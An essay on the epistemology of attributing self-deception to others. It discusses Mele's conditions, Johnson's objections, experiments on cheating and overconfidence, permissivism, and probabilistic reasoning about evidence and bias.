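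Researchers have also studied caffeine warnings by randomly assigning some people to self-affirmation, an exercise meant to make them less defensive. People who have just been reminded of their good qualities may have less need to resist bad news. In Reed and Aspinwall (1998), *Self-Affirmation Reduces Biased Processing of Health-Risk Information*, women students recalled their past acts of kindness before they read about caffeine and fibrocystic disease. *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* reports a randomized trial in which self-affirmation led people for whom a caffeine warning was highly relevant to rate the message more highly. Different beliefs about caffeine are unlikely to explain this, because chance decided who did the exercise. But the exercise might have put people in a more agreeable mood, in which case they would have rated any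 message more highly.

### Students who had the answers

None of these studies shows that anyone's belief was false. *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception* (Chance, Norton and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which people made predictions that could be proved wrong within minutes. University students took a ten-question general knowledge test. Half of them had the answers at the bottom of the page, with instructions to use them only for marking. These students scored much higher than the others, so many of them had presumably cheated. All the students then looked over a second test, without answers, predicted their scores and took it. Those who had been given the answers to the first test predicted higher scores than the others but did no better.

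In one of the experiments, students earned money for accurate predictions, and those who had seen the answers still predicted scores that were too high. Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015), in *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, take this as evidence that these students believed their predictions and were not just trying to avoid admitting that they had cheated.

The 2015 article also describes a version with 71 participants and four tests. Participants who had answers to the first test reported an average score of 7.89 on it, against 4.51 for the control group. They then predicted 6.28 on the second test and scored 4.94, while the control group predicted 5.46 and scored 5.00. By the fourth test, they overestimated their score by only 0.42 points, down from 1.34 on the second, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. They seem to have corrected most of their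 error because of two disappointing scores.

This design establishes the falsity condition much better than Kunda's does. A student who predicts a score of eight and gets five was wrong, and anyone with the marking sheet can see that. As with Carlos's driving test, a wrong forecast may still have been reasonable. But bad luck should affect both groups equally, so it can't easily explain why the students who had seen the answers were more overconfident.

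The design is weaker on the bias condition, because the experimenters varied whether students saw the answers but didn't vary what the students wanted. Students in both groups presumably wanted to be knowledgeable. Those with the answers also saw that they had scored high, and people often expect their next performance to match their last, even when they have good reason not to. A student might also glance at an answer and honestly feel that he had known it all along. Paying students for accurate predictions discourages insincere ones but doesn't prevent honest mistakes like these.

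Chance and colleagues have some evidence of a motive. Participants completed a questionnaire that measures self-deceptive enhancement, a general tendency to see oneself too favorably. Among the 36 people who had seen the answers, those who scored higher on the questionnaire overpredicted more on the second test. The correlation was 0.40, so the measure accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in overprediction. The control group showed no such relationship. This fits the idea that some participants wanted to take credit for their scores, but people who already thought they were clever might have taken the credit without particularly wanting to.

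A stronger design would give some students a reason to want a low score. The dot-tracking experiments in *Self-deception requires vagueness* came close to this, because some participants had a reason to want to be slow.

It is also uncertain how reliable the effect of the answer key is. In *People who cheat on tests accurately predict their performance on future tests*, Undorf, Mah and colleagues report four preregistered experiments with 90, 88, 102 and 214 participants. Participants cheated when they had the answers, but this made their predictions of their overall scores overconfident only in the second experiment, not in the first or fourth. In the third and fourth, cheating did not make them less accurate about which questions they would get right. A combined analysis of all four experiments provided evidence against the effect.

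Undorf and colleagues ran their first experiment online without time limits. In their second, a closer match to the original experiments, students took timed tests in classrooms and marked their own work, which may have made their high scores more impressive to them. Another team, in *The Influence of Self-Control and Social Status on Self-Deception*, also found that people given answer hints later predicted higher scores than they achieved. So the effect may depend on the setting, but an observer who knows only that a particular student cheated has little reason to conclude that the student now overestimates himself.

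### From a group to one person

Even a reliable difference between groups does not show which of their members are biased. Suppose that 100 women who drink a lot of coffee and 100 similar women who drink none read a warning about coffee, and that 50 of the coffee drinkers and 30 of the others reject it. If the groups differ only in the coffee drinkers' wish to keep drinking coffee, and that wish never makes anyone more willing to accept the warning, then 20 of the 50 rejected it because of the wish and the other 30 would have rejected it anyway. An observer who attributed all 50 rejections to the wish would be wrong about 30 of them.

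The observer might try to pick out the 20 for whom the motive made the difference by listening to everyone's reasons, but all 50 may say that the research looked weak. If he knows nothing else about a particular person, he should put the chance that the motive made the difference for her at 20 in 50, or 0.4.

Even that figure depends on the motive working in only one direction. The warning may frighten some coffee drinkers so much that they accept it too readily. If fear led 10 of them to accept a warning they would otherwise have rejected, then the total could still be 50 only if 30 others rejected it because of their motive. The comparison gives only the net effect on the group, which different mixtures of people can produce. Kunda's average ratings have the same limitation, since a drop of half a point could mean that every woman was slightly biased or that a few were very biased.

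An observer can sometimes learn a lot about an individual from a group result, though not necessarily about bias. Mele cites a survey of a million high school seniors, 25 percent of whom thought they were in the top 1 percent in their ability to get along with others. If they all meant the same thing by this, at most one in 25 of the students who put themselves in the top 1 percent was right. An observer could be at least 96 percent confident that any one of them was wrong, without meeting the student.

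But the students may not all have meant the same thing. Baumeister and Leith point out that people define vague traits in ways that suit them. One student may be thinking of how many friends he has and another of how rarely he quarrels, so more than 1 percent of students could be in the top 1 percent by their own definitions. Choosing a flattering definition may itself be a sign of motivation. But a student may also overrate himself innocently, because he sees all of his own friendships and few of anyone else's.

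Mele agrees with Baumeister and Leith that the best evidence that self-deception exists comes from combining many people's judgments. He also grants that Johnson's worries about definitively attributing self-deception to individuals are reasonable. The two positions are compatible because we can be sure that a group contains biased people without being able to tell which people they are.

### What an observer of one person can use

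Sam's friend can't observe how Sam would judge the evidence if he were indifferent to whether Sally is faithful, but he may be able to observe how Sam judges similar evidence about someone else. Mele suggests testing how well someone draws inferences about matters in which he has little or no stake. The friend could tell Sam about another couple, with the same years of evident devotion and the same recent late nights, and ask what he thinks is going on. If Sam says the wife is probably having an affair, he seems to apply a different standard to his own marriage.

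However, Sam may have a good reason to judge the two marriages differently. He knows things about Sally that no short story could include, such as how she behaves when she has something to hide. Similarly, Don may be stricter with other people's papers than with his own partly because he understands his own better. The comparison is fairest when the subject knows both cases about equally well.

A single difference could also be an accident. If Don referees many papers, a colleague might compare his reactions to ten objections to his own work with his reactions to ten similar objections to other people's. If he were equally likely to lean either way each time, the chance of his being more lenient toward himself in all ten pairs would be 1 in 1,024. So an observer can look for patterns in one person's judgments, as Baumeister and Leith do across many people's. But such a pattern would not show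 that Don's leniency comes from a wish rather than from his better knowledge of his own work, or that he was biased about this particular rejection.

An observer might instead wait for the desire to fade, as Don's did before he reread the comments and agreed with the referees. Because Don makes the later judgment himself, the observer largely avoids disputes about whose weighting of the evidence is correct. To check how much of the change came from rereading the comments, the observer could ask a colleague with no stake in the paper to read them twice, a few weeks apart. If the colleague's opinion hardly changes, rereading alone is less likely to explain why Don's did.

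This works less well for Sam. By the time he no longer cares whether Sally was faithful, he will probably have learned that she wasn't, and the late nights will then look much more suspicious than they could have before. He may also have a new motive, since after a divorce he might want to think that nobody could have known, or that he had suspected it from the start. His later opinion would be better evidence if he gave it before he learned the truth. Other desires may never fade; Beth, for example, may always want to have been her father's favorite.

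A later verdict can also help the observer judge whether the causal condition is met. If Don gives up his belief as soon as he reads the comments impartially, the belief probably depended on his earlier reading. But he might admit that he misread the comments and still think the rejection was wrong, because his senior colleague told him so. The observer would then have good evidence that Don was biased but not that the bias produced his belief.

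## Can an observer judge what the person's evidence supported?

Even if a detective shows Sam's friend that Sally is having an affair, and everyone can see that Sam doesn't want to believe it, Sam may still have had good evidence that she was faithful. Mele's warrant condition rules out such cases by requiring that Sam's data support an affair more than they support fidelity. Johnson gives two reasons why observers cannot establish that this condition is met. First, nobody ever knows with certainty what another person knows or is aware of. Second, people who agree on the evidence may have rational grounds for weighting it differently, which can change the side it favors.

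### What Sam has to go on

The friend told Sam about the theater and the lounge, so he thinks Sam has that evidence. But if the conversation took place at a noisy party, Sam may not have caught the name. Sam may also have evidence that the friend lacks. Suppose Sally has told Sam in confidence that Jones recently lost his wife and that she has promised to get him out of the house. She is lying, but her story explains both outings, so Sam's evidence as a whole might favor her being faithful. A friend who had never heard the story could easily conclude that Sam was believing against his evidence.

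Mele replies that we can learn a lot about what data a person has by studying him carefully. The friend could ask Sam what Sally has said about Jones. But Sam could not list everything he has noticed about Sally during a long marriage, and the warrant condition concerns the evidence he had at the time. As Johnson points out, even after the truth comes out, observers have to infer who knew what and when. After a divorce, Sam might sincerely misremember when he first heard Jones's name.

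It is also unclear how aware a person has to be of something for it to count as his evidence. Beth turns her attention away from memories of her father leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. If only the memories she dwelt on counted as her evidence, she could avoid believing against her evidence just by ignoring the unpleasant ones. So her evidence has to include memories she could recall but doesn't. It is less plausible that it includes memories buried so deeply that she can't recall them, and her mother may not know whether Beth can still recall the ones about her father.

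### Where Sam starts

Suppose now that the friend knows exactly what Sam knows, and they agree that the recent signs, taken together, are five times as likely if Sally is having an affair as if she isn't. To work out how likely an affair is, they also need to know how likely it was before the signs appeared. If the odds were 1 to 20, the signs raise them to 5 to 20, a 20 percent chance. If the odds were 1 to 2, the signs raise them to 5 to 2, about a 71 percent chance. Sam's belief that Sally is faithful is reasonable in the first case but not in the second, even though the signs are the same.

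If Sam started with a one-in-six chance that Sally was having an affair, or odds of 1 to 5, the signs make an affair and no affair equally likely. So an observer who says that Sam believes against his evidence assumes that he should have started with a higher chance. Mele's test with an impartial panel has the same problem. If the panelists also agree that the signs count five to one, those who start above one in six will conclude that Sally is having an affair, and those who start below it will conclude that she isn't. The vote would show where most panelists start, but not whether Sam was wrong to start somewhere else.

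The weight given to the signs also matters. If Sam and his friend both start with odds of 1 to 4 that there is an affair, signs that favor an affair five to one raise its probability to about 56 percent, while signs that favor it three to one raise it to only about 43 percent. Johnson's second reason is therefore serious when the evidence is fairly evenly balanced, because a modest difference in weighting can change the verdict.

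Part of Sam's starting point is evidence he already has. He and his friend might both give odds of 1 to 2 that the wife is unfaithful in a couple they know nothing about. If Sally's years of devotion are ten times as likely from a wife who is still faithful as from one who isn't, they lower Sam's odds to 1 to 20. His friend, who has mostly seen her at dinner parties, may still be near 1 to 2. The friend might think Sam is weighting the evidence badly when Sam has more of it.

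An observer can sometimes criticize a starting point without having a better one to propose. Suppose Sam says the odds that Sally was having an affair were 1 to 10,000, but the only support he offers is that their marriage is happy. If he also accepts that affairs are fairly common in happy marriages, his figure conflicts with his own beliefs. Or suppose he had always said that about one wife in three has an affair and that he had no reason to think Sally was different. If he began to call her an exception only when she started coming home late, and he had learned nothing new in her favor, he seems to have changed his starting point because he disliked the conclusion it led to.

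But Sam may just be more trusting than his friend. They might have started from different odds that each fit with his other beliefs, and neither might have changed his odds to suit a wish. Philosophers disagree about whether both could then be rational.

### Can the same evidence support two answers?

Permissivism is the view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational response to a proposition. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that none do. As Jackson and LaFore explain in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, one such body of evidence is enough to make permissivism true, so permissivism does not imply that Sam's evidence allows several responses. They mention jurors who hear the same evidence and seem to disagree rationally about whether the defendant is guilty. Paleobiologists who share the same evidence also disagree about whether the spikes and plates on a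 *Stegosaurus*'s back regulated its temperature, defended it, or helped members of the species recognize one another. There is no obvious reason to call any of these paleobiologists irrational.

Defenders of uniqueness think there is an objective fact about what a body of evidence supports as a whole, though people may misjudge it. The philosopher Roger White also argues that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If Sam's evidence allowed him to believe either that Sally was faithful or that she wasn't, something unconnected with the truth would have to settle which he believed. He would also seem to be free to switch between the two whenever he liked. A self-deceiver could then let his wishes decide and still claim to be rational.

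Many permissivists reply that evidence supports a proposition only relative to a person's standards, such as how much he values simple explanations. Sam's evidence and standards together may allow him just one response, so he could not rationally switch to another, even if a friend with different standards could rationally respond differently. Balin (2022), in *A Defense of Impermissivism*, grants that this version of permissivism does not appear to face the arbitrariness objection, but still defends uniqueness. *Plausible Permissivism* argues that the usual motivations for uniqueness either rest on a misunderstanding of permissivism or assume what they are supposed to prove.

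One standard that permissivists mention is how a person weighs believing truths against avoiding errors. A difference in this standard could explain why Sam believes that Sally is faithful while a more cautious friend suspends judgment. It is less clear how this difference alone could lead them to opposite beliefs, since caution makes people want more evidence for either conclusion. Different starting probabilities can more easily lead to opposite beliefs, and orthodox subjective Bayesianism, a theory of how people should revise their probabilities, allows rational people to start from different ones.

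An observer may not have to settle this dispute. Suppose any starting odds of an affair between 1 to 20 and 1 to 2 are reasonable. If the signs are 100 times as likely if Sally is having an affair as if she isn't, the chance of an affair is about 83 percent at the low end of the range and 98 percent at the high end, so Sam's evidence favors an affair wherever he starts. If the signs are only one and a half times as likely, the chance is between about 7 and 43 percent, and his evidence favors fidelity throughout the range. If they are five times as likely, the chance is between 20 and about 71 percent, and the observer can't say which side the evidence favors without choosing a starting point.

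On this view, the cases in which Mele concedes that people can legitimately disagree about a person's evidence are those where the reasonable range includes 50 percent. Johnson needs this to be true of every case, or at least every case of self-deception.

*Extreme Permissivism Revisited* rejects the view that the same evidence can make it rational to believe p and also rational to believe not-p. Even if that is right, the range of rational estimates of the chance of an affair could run from 20 to 71 percent. If belief requires at least 75 percent confidence, Sam could rationally believe that Sally is faithful when he puts the chance of an affair at 20 percent, while a friend who puts it at 71 percent should not yet believe either way. They would not hold opposite beliefs, but they would disagree about which side the evidence favors.

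Uniqueness would not give the observer certainty either. Even if exactly one response to Sam's evidence is rational, the observer still has to know which one. Jackson and LaFore cite the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield's point that a person can rationally be unsure which beliefs a body of evidence makes rational. Johnson's objection can therefore hold even if permissivism is false.

Self-deceivers can have evidence as strong as 100 to 1 against their belief, because people can avoid thinking about much of the evidence they have. Johnson might add that self-deceivers rarely face such strong evidence, since it would usually make the belief too hard to keep, but only the contrary evidence that a person perceives has that effect. Beth, for example, could have overwhelming evidence that her father preferred her brothers' company, in photographs and memories that she knows well but rarely dwells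 on. An observer who learned that she had this evidence could be confident that it supported that conclusion without sharing her starting view of how likely the conclusion was.

### Evidence that a person never gathered

The warrant condition applies only to data a person has, so someone can avoid meeting it by not looking for evidence, as Betty, the campaign staffer, may have done.

But Betty's evidence may support the candidate less than it seems to. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that what evidence supports depends on what the person knows about how it was selected. A juror who has heard only the prosecution's case should keep an open mind if it was no stronger than he would expect from one-sided advocacy. Salow argues on these grounds that nobody can knowingly bias an inquiry toward the conclusion he wants. If you asked a loyal friend to tell you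 whether you are popular only if you are, his silence would be evidence that you are not.

To put invented figures on Betty's case, suppose the rumors she has heard make the odds 2 to 1 that the candidate is sexist. She asks five colleagues, and all five praise him. Campaign staff are loyal, so each would praise him with probability 0.95 if he weren't sexist and 0.9 if he were. Assuming their answers are independent, praise from all five is only about 1.3 times as likely if he isn't sexist as if he is, so the chance that he is sexist falls from 67 percent to about 60 percent. If Betty instead treats her colleagues as impartial witnesses, each three times as likely to praise a man who isn't sexist, she will put the chance below 1 percent.

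In that case Betty's evidence still favors the rumors, and she meets the warrant condition. Salow notes that people plausibly give too little weight to how their evidence was selected, which would explain why she doesn't realize that hers still favors the rumors. Observers may also find it easier to discover whom she asked than to discover everything she learned from those people.

This does not cover every case of selective gathering, because it applies only if Betty knows enough about her search to see that it was one-sided. Suppose she sets out to read the candidate's whole voting record, but her hope makes her careless and she skips a page of damaging votes without noticing. She has no reason to suspect anything is missing, so what she has read may really favor him. Salow's argument concerns people who bias an inquiry on purpose and know they are doing it, and Mele does not describe Betty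 that way.

Someone who deliberately avoids some evidence can still have other evidence. Ellen, the biology student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has not read her teacher's email, but she has seen its subject line and knows that the teacher has tried to catch her after class. Teachers don't usually try this hard to reach a student when all is well. Her friends can reasonably think her evidence favors bad news without knowing what is in the email, though she may have reassuring evidence they haven't seen.

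### Evidence within reach

An observer could instead ask what the evidence readily available to the person supported, including any she overlooked. Availability helps to distinguish refusing evidence from lacking it. *What is Knowledge Resistance?* (2021), from PERITIA, a European research project on trust in experts, points out that people can resist evidence only if it is available to them.

In *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators* (2024), the philosopher Mona Simion gives a more exact account of availability. She argues that a fact is evidence for a proposition for a person if he is in a position to know the fact and it makes the proposition more probable given his total evidence. She describes three limits on what people are in a position to know. The fact must be of a kind they can take in and process. Your car in the driveway is evidence for Simion that you are home, but not for her three-year-old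 son, who can't yet make the connection. There must also not be too many facts to take in at once. Finally, the fact must be easy to find in the person's surroundings, as a story in a newspaper on the table is and a letter under the doormat is not.

Simion applies these limits to a type of thinker, not to an individual with his particular wishes and biases. If Sally leaves a note from Jones on the kitchen table where Sam eats breakfast, the note can be evidence for Sam even if he is too biased to take it in. This makes it easier for an observer to judge Sam's evidence, because the observer may be able to see where the note was without knowing whether Sam noticed it.

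The difference also matters when a person refuses to believe what he hears. Simion imagines a detective who learns that John is a butler, is very nice, and has an impeccable record. Someone also tells the detective that a witness saw the only butler who fits this description stab the victim. Wishful thinking keeps the detective from believing this last fact, and he concludes from the others that John is innocent. If his evidence includes only what he knows, Simion argues, then it supports his conclusion, and his wishful thinking has in effect justified his belief. On her account, the unwelcome fact is still part of his evidence. Defenders of the narrower view could reply that he at least knows what he was told about the stabbing, which is strong evidence of John's guilt. On either account, an observer can use the report to argue that the detective's evidence didn't support his conclusion,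 without showing that he believed the report.

Not everything that is easy to find counts as evidence on Simion's account, though. She distinguishes being in a position to know something from being in a position to come to know it. Coming to know it may require turning around, going into another room or making a phone call. Helen would have to open the drawer to see the hotel bill, so the bill is not yet part of her evidence. Betty would likewise have to ask other people about her candidate. Mele's "readily available" evidence therefore seems to include more than Simion would count.

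Simion allows that people may sometimes have a duty to gather evidence that they are only in a position to come to know. In *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* (2024), she discusses attempts to explain the failure to gather such evidence as a breach of a social or moral duty, and argues that the social explanation is too weak. An observer who blames Betty for not asking more people needs some view about how many she should have asked. It might be reasonable to expect her to ask two former employees but not twenty.

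An observer who judges by the available evidence does not have to find out exactly what Betty saw, heard and remembered, but he must decide how much she could reasonably have been expected to find. He also has to consider what all the available evidence supports, including any that favors the candidate, and he may have searched selectively himself. If ten former employees were easy to reach and he spoke only to the two who had complained, he has not shown that the available evidence favored the rumors.

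### Doing without the warrant condition

Mele does not consider the warrant condition necessary, so an observer might leave open what Betty's evidence supported and say only that her hopes led her, in a biased way, to a false belief. This would avoid Johnson's objection to that condition, but Mele claims only that all four conditions together are sufficient for self-deception, not that the other three are.

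Richard Holton's objection to Mele, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, concerns a woman whose available data favor p. She ignores some of the data because they would undermine a belief she cherishes, and she readily admits this. If her belief is false and resulted from the way she treated the data, she could meet the other three conditions. But Holton would call her willfully ignorant, not self-deceived, because she makes no mistake about what she is doing. Mele's later condition about reasoning would exclude her, but it would also give observers more to prove in other cases.

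Dropping the condition also makes it harder to distinguish self-deception from wishful thinking. The woman who planned a picnic without checking the forecast had no evidence of rain. If her wish for good weather kept her from looking, she too may have formed a false belief through bias. An observer could call her self-deceived, but many people would find the term too strong for ordinary optimism.

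The observer must still establish bias, and he may now have less evidence of it, because believing against the evidence can itself be evidence of bias. Suppose he initially thinks a person is as likely to be biased as not. To use invented figures, if the evidence favors p, perhaps 80 percent of unbiased people and 95 percent of biased people would believe p, so learning that this person believes it raises the chance that the person is biased only to about 54 percent. If the evidence favors not-p, perhaps 10 percent of unbiased people and 70 percent of biased people would still believe p, and the chance rises to about 88 percent. An observer who has no view about what the evidence supports cannot use the person's belief in this way.

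An observer may not need to judge what the evidence supported if he can see bias in how the person searches for it. Ellen's friends can watch her leave the email unread and hurry away from her teacher, and Betty's colleagues can notice that she asks only people who admire the candidate. They still have to show that a wish explains this behavior, but they have something to investigate besides the belief itself. Rex, however, had all the referees' comments in front of him and misread them alone at his desk. A colleague who couldn't say whether the comments justified the rejection would have much less reason to suspect that Rex had read them with bias.

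## Whether attributions can be justified without certainty

Johnson's objections about falsity, bias and warrant concern what observers can find out. He also suggests that self-deception lasts only while the truth is uncertain, which would explain why observers can never be sure of it. He describes self-deception as a "shadow-land epistemic phenomenon" that disappears in "the light of overwhelming fact." He sees a hint of this in Mele's remark that the evidence against Sally must be weak enough for Sam to go on trusting her but strong enough for someone to call him self-deceived.

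### Ambiguity and flagrant evidence

Experiments give the thesis some support. In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) had 79 college students judge whether pictures showed more red dots on the left, more on the right, or equal numbers. The numbers were so close that the students largely had to guess. They took four tests of 20 pictures each. On the first test, 38 students could see the answers, much as in the experiments by Chance and colleagues. All the students predicted their scores on the later tests. After the second and third tests, they were told nothing about their performance, that their grade was below average, or their exact score. Each student went through the series three times, once with each kind of feedback.

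By the fourth test, without feedback, the students who had seen the answers predicted 12.21 correct answers and got 7.82. With the vague message they predicted 10.02 and got 8.42, and with exact scores they predicted 8.34 and got 8.55. Students who had never seen any answers also overestimated their scores without feedback, by about three points, so seeing the answers explains only part of the overestimate in that condition. With the vague message, those who had seen the answers still predicted almost two points more than those who hadn't, but this difference disappeared with exact scores.

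Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a student's experience of one kind of feedback may have affected a later series. In the series with exact scores, the students who had seen the answers predicted only 10.39 for the second test before they had heard any score, compared with 13.76 in the series without feedback, so they may already have become more cautious. Still, the result agrees with the dot-tracking experiments in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, and people plausibly deceive themselves more easily when they lack precise information.

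The experimenters, however, knew every score and chose how much to tell the students. So the evidence that self-deception depends on ambiguity comes from cases in which observers could check whether p was true. Johnson's conclusion requires that whatever is unclear to the self-deceiver is also unclear to everyone else, but the experimenters did not share the students' uncertainty.

People also seem to deceive themselves when the evidence against their beliefs is plain. In another commentary on Mele's article, the psychologists Dennis Krebs, J'Anne Ward and Tim Racine mention strong forms of self-deception in which people hold on to beliefs despite "incontrovertible contradictory evidence." Rorty (1994), in *User-Friendly Self-Deception*, gives the example of a nervous new teacher who ignores her students' boredom, which a visitor in the back row could see at once. Rorty compares the self-deceiver's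 methods to a magician's, since both draw attention to something harmless. A gambler who doesn't want to notice her lover's roving eye can arrange to meet him at the race track instead of at a disco.

Attending to the facts might end the teacher's self-deception, but that doesn't limit what the visitor can know. It is harder for the visitor to see why the teacher ignores the boredom, and even flagrant evidence that p is false can leave her motive uncertain. Rorty points out that such a habit can outlast the fear that started it, so a teacher who has become confident but is still boring may ignore her students just as she did when she was nervous.

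### Hindsight

Johnson allows hindsight as a possible exception, but hindsight can show that a belief was false without showing what evidence the believer had. Galeotti (2020), in *Political Self-Deception revisited*, a reply to critics of her book on self-deceived political leaders, agrees that often only hindsight gives a clear view of the data. She adds that people always argue about what evidence was clearly available when the leaders made their decision. If a government attacks another country over weapons that turn out not to exist, everyone learns that its belief was false, but not what the intelligence reports supported or which of them the president read.

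Hindsight also doesn't settle whether a person was sincere. Kenneth Lay was the chairman of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, writes that Lay "likely felt" wholeheartedly sincere in what he said. The word "likely" is appropriate even years later, because the bankruptcy revealed the company's condition but not what Lay had believed about it or about himself.

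### Evidence that falls short of proof

Mele answers Johnson in the last part of his 1997 response to commentators. He points out that he never claimed we can be certain who is self-deceived, but he thinks we can have "significant evidence" that someone meets his conditions. We can have good grounds for thinking that a person holds a belief we know to be false. For the other conditions, Mele relies on close study of the person, the impartial panel, and tests of how the person reasons when they have little at stake. Mele adds that Johnson need not disagree, because Johnson is concerned with definitive attributions.

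A judgment can be reasonable without being certain, and this seems true of attributions of self-deception too. A doctor may diagnose appendicitis from a patient's pain, fever and blood tests, and operate, knowing that a few such patients turn out to have a healthy appendix. Her diagnosis is reasonable even when it is wrong. If reasonable belief required certainty, Sam's friend could not reasonably believe that Sam trusts Sally, let alone that he deceives himself about her.

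Johnson makes another, more troubling claim in the abstract of *Real ascriptions of self-deception are fallible moral judgments*, which is that actual attributions "require large inferences and may frequently be in error." If most patients with these symptoms had a healthy appendix, the doctor's diagnosis would not be reasonable. But Johnson doesn't estimate how often attributions are wrong, and doing so would be hard without a reliable way to tell who is self-deceived. The error rate probably also depends on the observer. Someone who calls another person self-deceived in the middle of a quarrel is more likely to be wrong than someone who has hired a detective, asked Sam what he knows, and checked how he judges other marriages.

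### Lies and intentions

People can also be wrong when they call someone a liar, but they often have good reason to do so. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, holds that a deceiver must intend to deceive but may merely be unconvinced of what she gets another person to believe. An observer cannot see what she believes or intends. But if Sally tells Sam that she will be working late, and the detective photographs her with Jones at the theater that evening, the detective can reasonably conclude that she lied, because she is unlikely to have been mistaken about where she was.

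Judgments about intention can also be justified without certainty. A jury deciding whether a man who ran over his business partner meant to do it can consider whether he braked, what he stood to gain, and what he had said to friends. In many countries the jurors must be sure beyond reasonable doubt to convict him, but that is less than certainty.

So being partly hidden doesn't make self-deception impossible to attribute reasonably, but it may be harder to establish than lying. Sally knows that she is lying, so she can confess, or leave a record such as a message telling Jones what she told Sam. Sam can't confess to self-deception while it lasts. The observer also has to find out how Sam came to keep his belief, whereas how Sally learned the truth doesn't affect whether she lied.

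An observer who suspects self-deception also has to rule out lying. Wehofsits notes that opposing camps in disputes about climate change or police violence accuse each other of both deception and denial. They often defend far-fetched positions so vehemently that it seems reasonable to assume they believe them. Such vehemence is some evidence of sincerity, but liars also have a reason to sound convinced.

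Physical measurements may not settle whether someone is self-deceived either. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* discusses people who received only uncertain feedback on their performance. Their behavior and the electrical activity of their skin showed some features of deception. Two proposed explanations are compatible with the measurements. The people may have been telling a "partial lie," neither fully deceptive nor fully honest, or they may have deceived themselves about their performance before deceiving someone else.

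### The best explanation

Rorty thinks that people typically justify attributing self-deception by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The observer starts from an account of what the person would normally believe, notice and infer, and then asks why she doesn't. One of Rorty's examples is a Roman Catholic who denies that she has lost her faith and still goes to Mass, but takes part woodenly. The evidence of self-deception is a long pattern of behavior. A single absent-minded prayer is no sign of it, because anyone's mind can wander.

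The woman's behavior could have explanations other than self-deception. She may know that she has lost her faith and go to Mass to please her mother, or she may still believe but be depressed. An observer can look for evidence that separates these explanations. If she also goes to Mass when she is traveling alone, she is probably not doing it for her mother. If she is lively everywhere except in church, depression becomes less likely.

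Baderin (2020), in *From political self-deception to self-deception in political theory*, applies this kind of reasoning to political philosophers. John Rawls thought self-respect was very important, and many later philosophers broadly accept his account of it but disagree about which economic conditions support it. Rawls emphasized equal rights and liberties, not income. O'Neill, who discusses an economy of widely shared ownership, thinks self-respect depends on dispersing control over productive resources. Tomasi, who opposes policies that protect people from economic insecurity, thinks it requires experiencing economic risk. Each seems to find that self-respect depends on the arrangements he already favors.

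Baderin thinks that motivated reasoning plausibly explains this pattern, and that differences in the evidence available at different times would not. She also cites research in which people encountered moral arguments against capital punishment that did not appeal to its consequences. They came to think it was a weaker deterrent as well as more immoral, apparently adjusting their view of the facts to fit their moral view.

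However, a philosopher might favor an economic system partly because he already thinks it supports self-respect, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. Baderin's explanation therefore depends on her assumption that these philosophers had other reasons for their preferences. Their earlier writings might confirm or disprove that assumption. She does not accuse any individual philosopher of bias, because she thinks bias is very difficult to establish without direct access to a person's psychological processes. She also thinks most of them are closer to wishful thinking than to self-deception, since they have largely ignored the empirical research and have not formed their beliefs in reaction to contrary evidence.

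The best available explanation may still be improbable. If an observer gives the churchgoer a 0.4 chance of being self-deceived, a 0.35 chance of wanting to please her mother, and a 0.25 chance of being depressed, then self-deception is the best of the three explanations but is probably wrong. The observer would have good reason to investigate further, but not yet to call her self-deceived.

### Four conditions at once

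An observer can be fairly sure of each of Mele's original four conditions but much less sure that all four hold. Suppose Sam's friend gives each condition a probability of 0.9. If the conditions are independent, so that learning whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. To be 0.9 confident of all four, he would need to give each a probability of about 0.974.

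If the conditions are not independent, the probability that all four hold can be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Each has a 0.1 chance of failing. If no two can fail together, the chance that any of them fails is the sum of these, 0.4, which leaves 0.6. If they can only fail all at once, the chance that any fails is 0.1, which leaves 0.9.

Mele's causal condition cannot hold unless his bias condition does, because a biased treatment of the evidence can't cause a belief if there was no such treatment. So when the friend gave the causal condition a probability of 0.9, he already allowed for the chance that Sam was not biased. That leaves three conditions to combine. If they are independent, the probability that all of Mele's conditions hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If they aren't, it lies between 0.7 and 0.9. It is likely to be above 0.73, because believing something false against one's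 evidence is a sign of bias.

Conclusive proof of the affair would make it certain that Sam's belief is false, but with the other figures unchanged, it would raise the probability of self-deception only from 0.73 to 0.81. Becoming certain of what Sam's evidence supported would help the friend about as much.

The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the probability that Sam is self-deceived is at least 0.73. It is at most 0.9, the probability that his belief is false. If the friend also requires Mele's two later conditions, on doubt and reasoning, and gives each an independent probability of 0.9, his estimate of the probability that all six hold falls to about 0.59, although Sam is no less likely to be self-deceived than before.

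### Observers with different thresholds

The friend has to decide whether 0.73 is enough, and another friend might decide differently. Johnson wonders whether psychoanalysts attribute self-deception more readily than other people, and if so, whether they are more perceptive or only have a lower threshold.

Suppose two equally perceptive observers notice the same signs in a group of 200 people, half of whom are self-deceived. Sixty people show strong signs, and 50 of them are self-deceived. Another 60 show moderate signs, and 30 of them are. The other 80 show weak signs or none, and 20 of them are. The strict observer attributes self-deception only to people with strong signs, so she is right about 50 of them and wrong about 10. The lenient observer also includes people with moderate signs, so he is right about 80 and wrong about 40. They disagree about the 60 people with moderate signs, although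 neither has misread the evidence.

An observer with more acumen might also pick out 120 people but be right about 95 of them. Counting attributions alone would not distinguish this observer from the lenient one. To answer Johnson's question about psychoanalysts, we would need to know which of the people they judge really are self-deceived. Observers may also mean different things by "self-deceived", as people who judged Mele's stories seem to have done.

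### Blame for faulty thinking

Johnson thinks mistaken attributions matter more because attributions are moral judgments. Suppose a landlord has deceived himself into believing an old boiler is safe. If it injures a tenant, he can't escape responsibility by saying he believed it was safe, because he ought to have known better. Johnson argues that when we call him self-deceived, we blame him "not for bad actions but for faulty thinking."

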